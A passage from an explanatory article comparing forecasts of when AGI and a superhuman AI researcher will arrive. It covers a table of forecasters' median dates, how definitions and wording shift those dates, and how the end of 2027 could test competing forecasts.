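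thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are now overreacting. The post also argues that people who revised their dates sharply in November should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already reported faster progress.

### The dates side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Those answers and July forecasts from the platform Metaculus give a range of current dates. The table also includes older forecasts that people still cite.

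| Forecasters | Asked in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project's survey | For 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
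| Metaculus, "first general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | "Advanced AI", as the tournament defined it | 2046 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
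| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | "Advanced AI", as the tournament defined it | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The institute's 2050 date assumes that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Panellists first estimated the chance of this, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave a date on that assumption. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it happens at all gives an overall chance of about 40%, so the date with an unconditional even chance is later than 2050. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI still overstates their confidence in an early arrival.

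The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. A system has to be for sale, stay below a cost limit and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. One that could do an accountant's whole job but not a barrister's would not qualify.

### Disagreement about pace and about definitions

Definitions and wording strongly affect forecasts, even among people with the same background. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the automation of every occupation are 56 years apart, although the two terms describe nearly the same machines. Researchers can't have expected progress to be both fast and slow, so most of that gap must come from the wording and what it brings to mind. AI Impacts doesn't know exactly why the gap is so large.

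AI researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 of them, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI had already arrived, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small and may not be typical. Better forecasts of future progress would not settle this disagreement.

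Experts still disagree widely when they are asked the same question. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a respondent's date. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

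The widest gap today also seems to be mostly about pace. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, enough to automate all white-collar work. That is a higher standard of ability than the institute's 90th percentile, yet they expect it more than 20 years earlier. The institute's panel may need time to agree that AGI exists, and the cost limit could add further delay, but these would plausibly account for only a few of those years.

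The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes one reason for the difference. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each further step in AI has cost more than the last, and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The tasks from 2016 support both sides. AI did the mathematics task decades before researchers expected, but the laundry task has taken longer than they expected, even though most of them thought it was nearly solved.

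The end of 2027 should provide a useful test, though the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by then would be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that it arrives by then and another gives 2%. If it arrives, someone who began undecided between them should favour the first by 30 to 1. If it doesn't, she should favour the second by only about 2.5 to 1, because the first forecaster had allowed a 40% chance of being wrong. She would learn little if AI development paused for a long time, because the early forecasts assume no substantial slowdown. To judge whether the AI had arrived, she would also need to know whether a company would rather keep it than its researchers, which outsiders can't easily observe.
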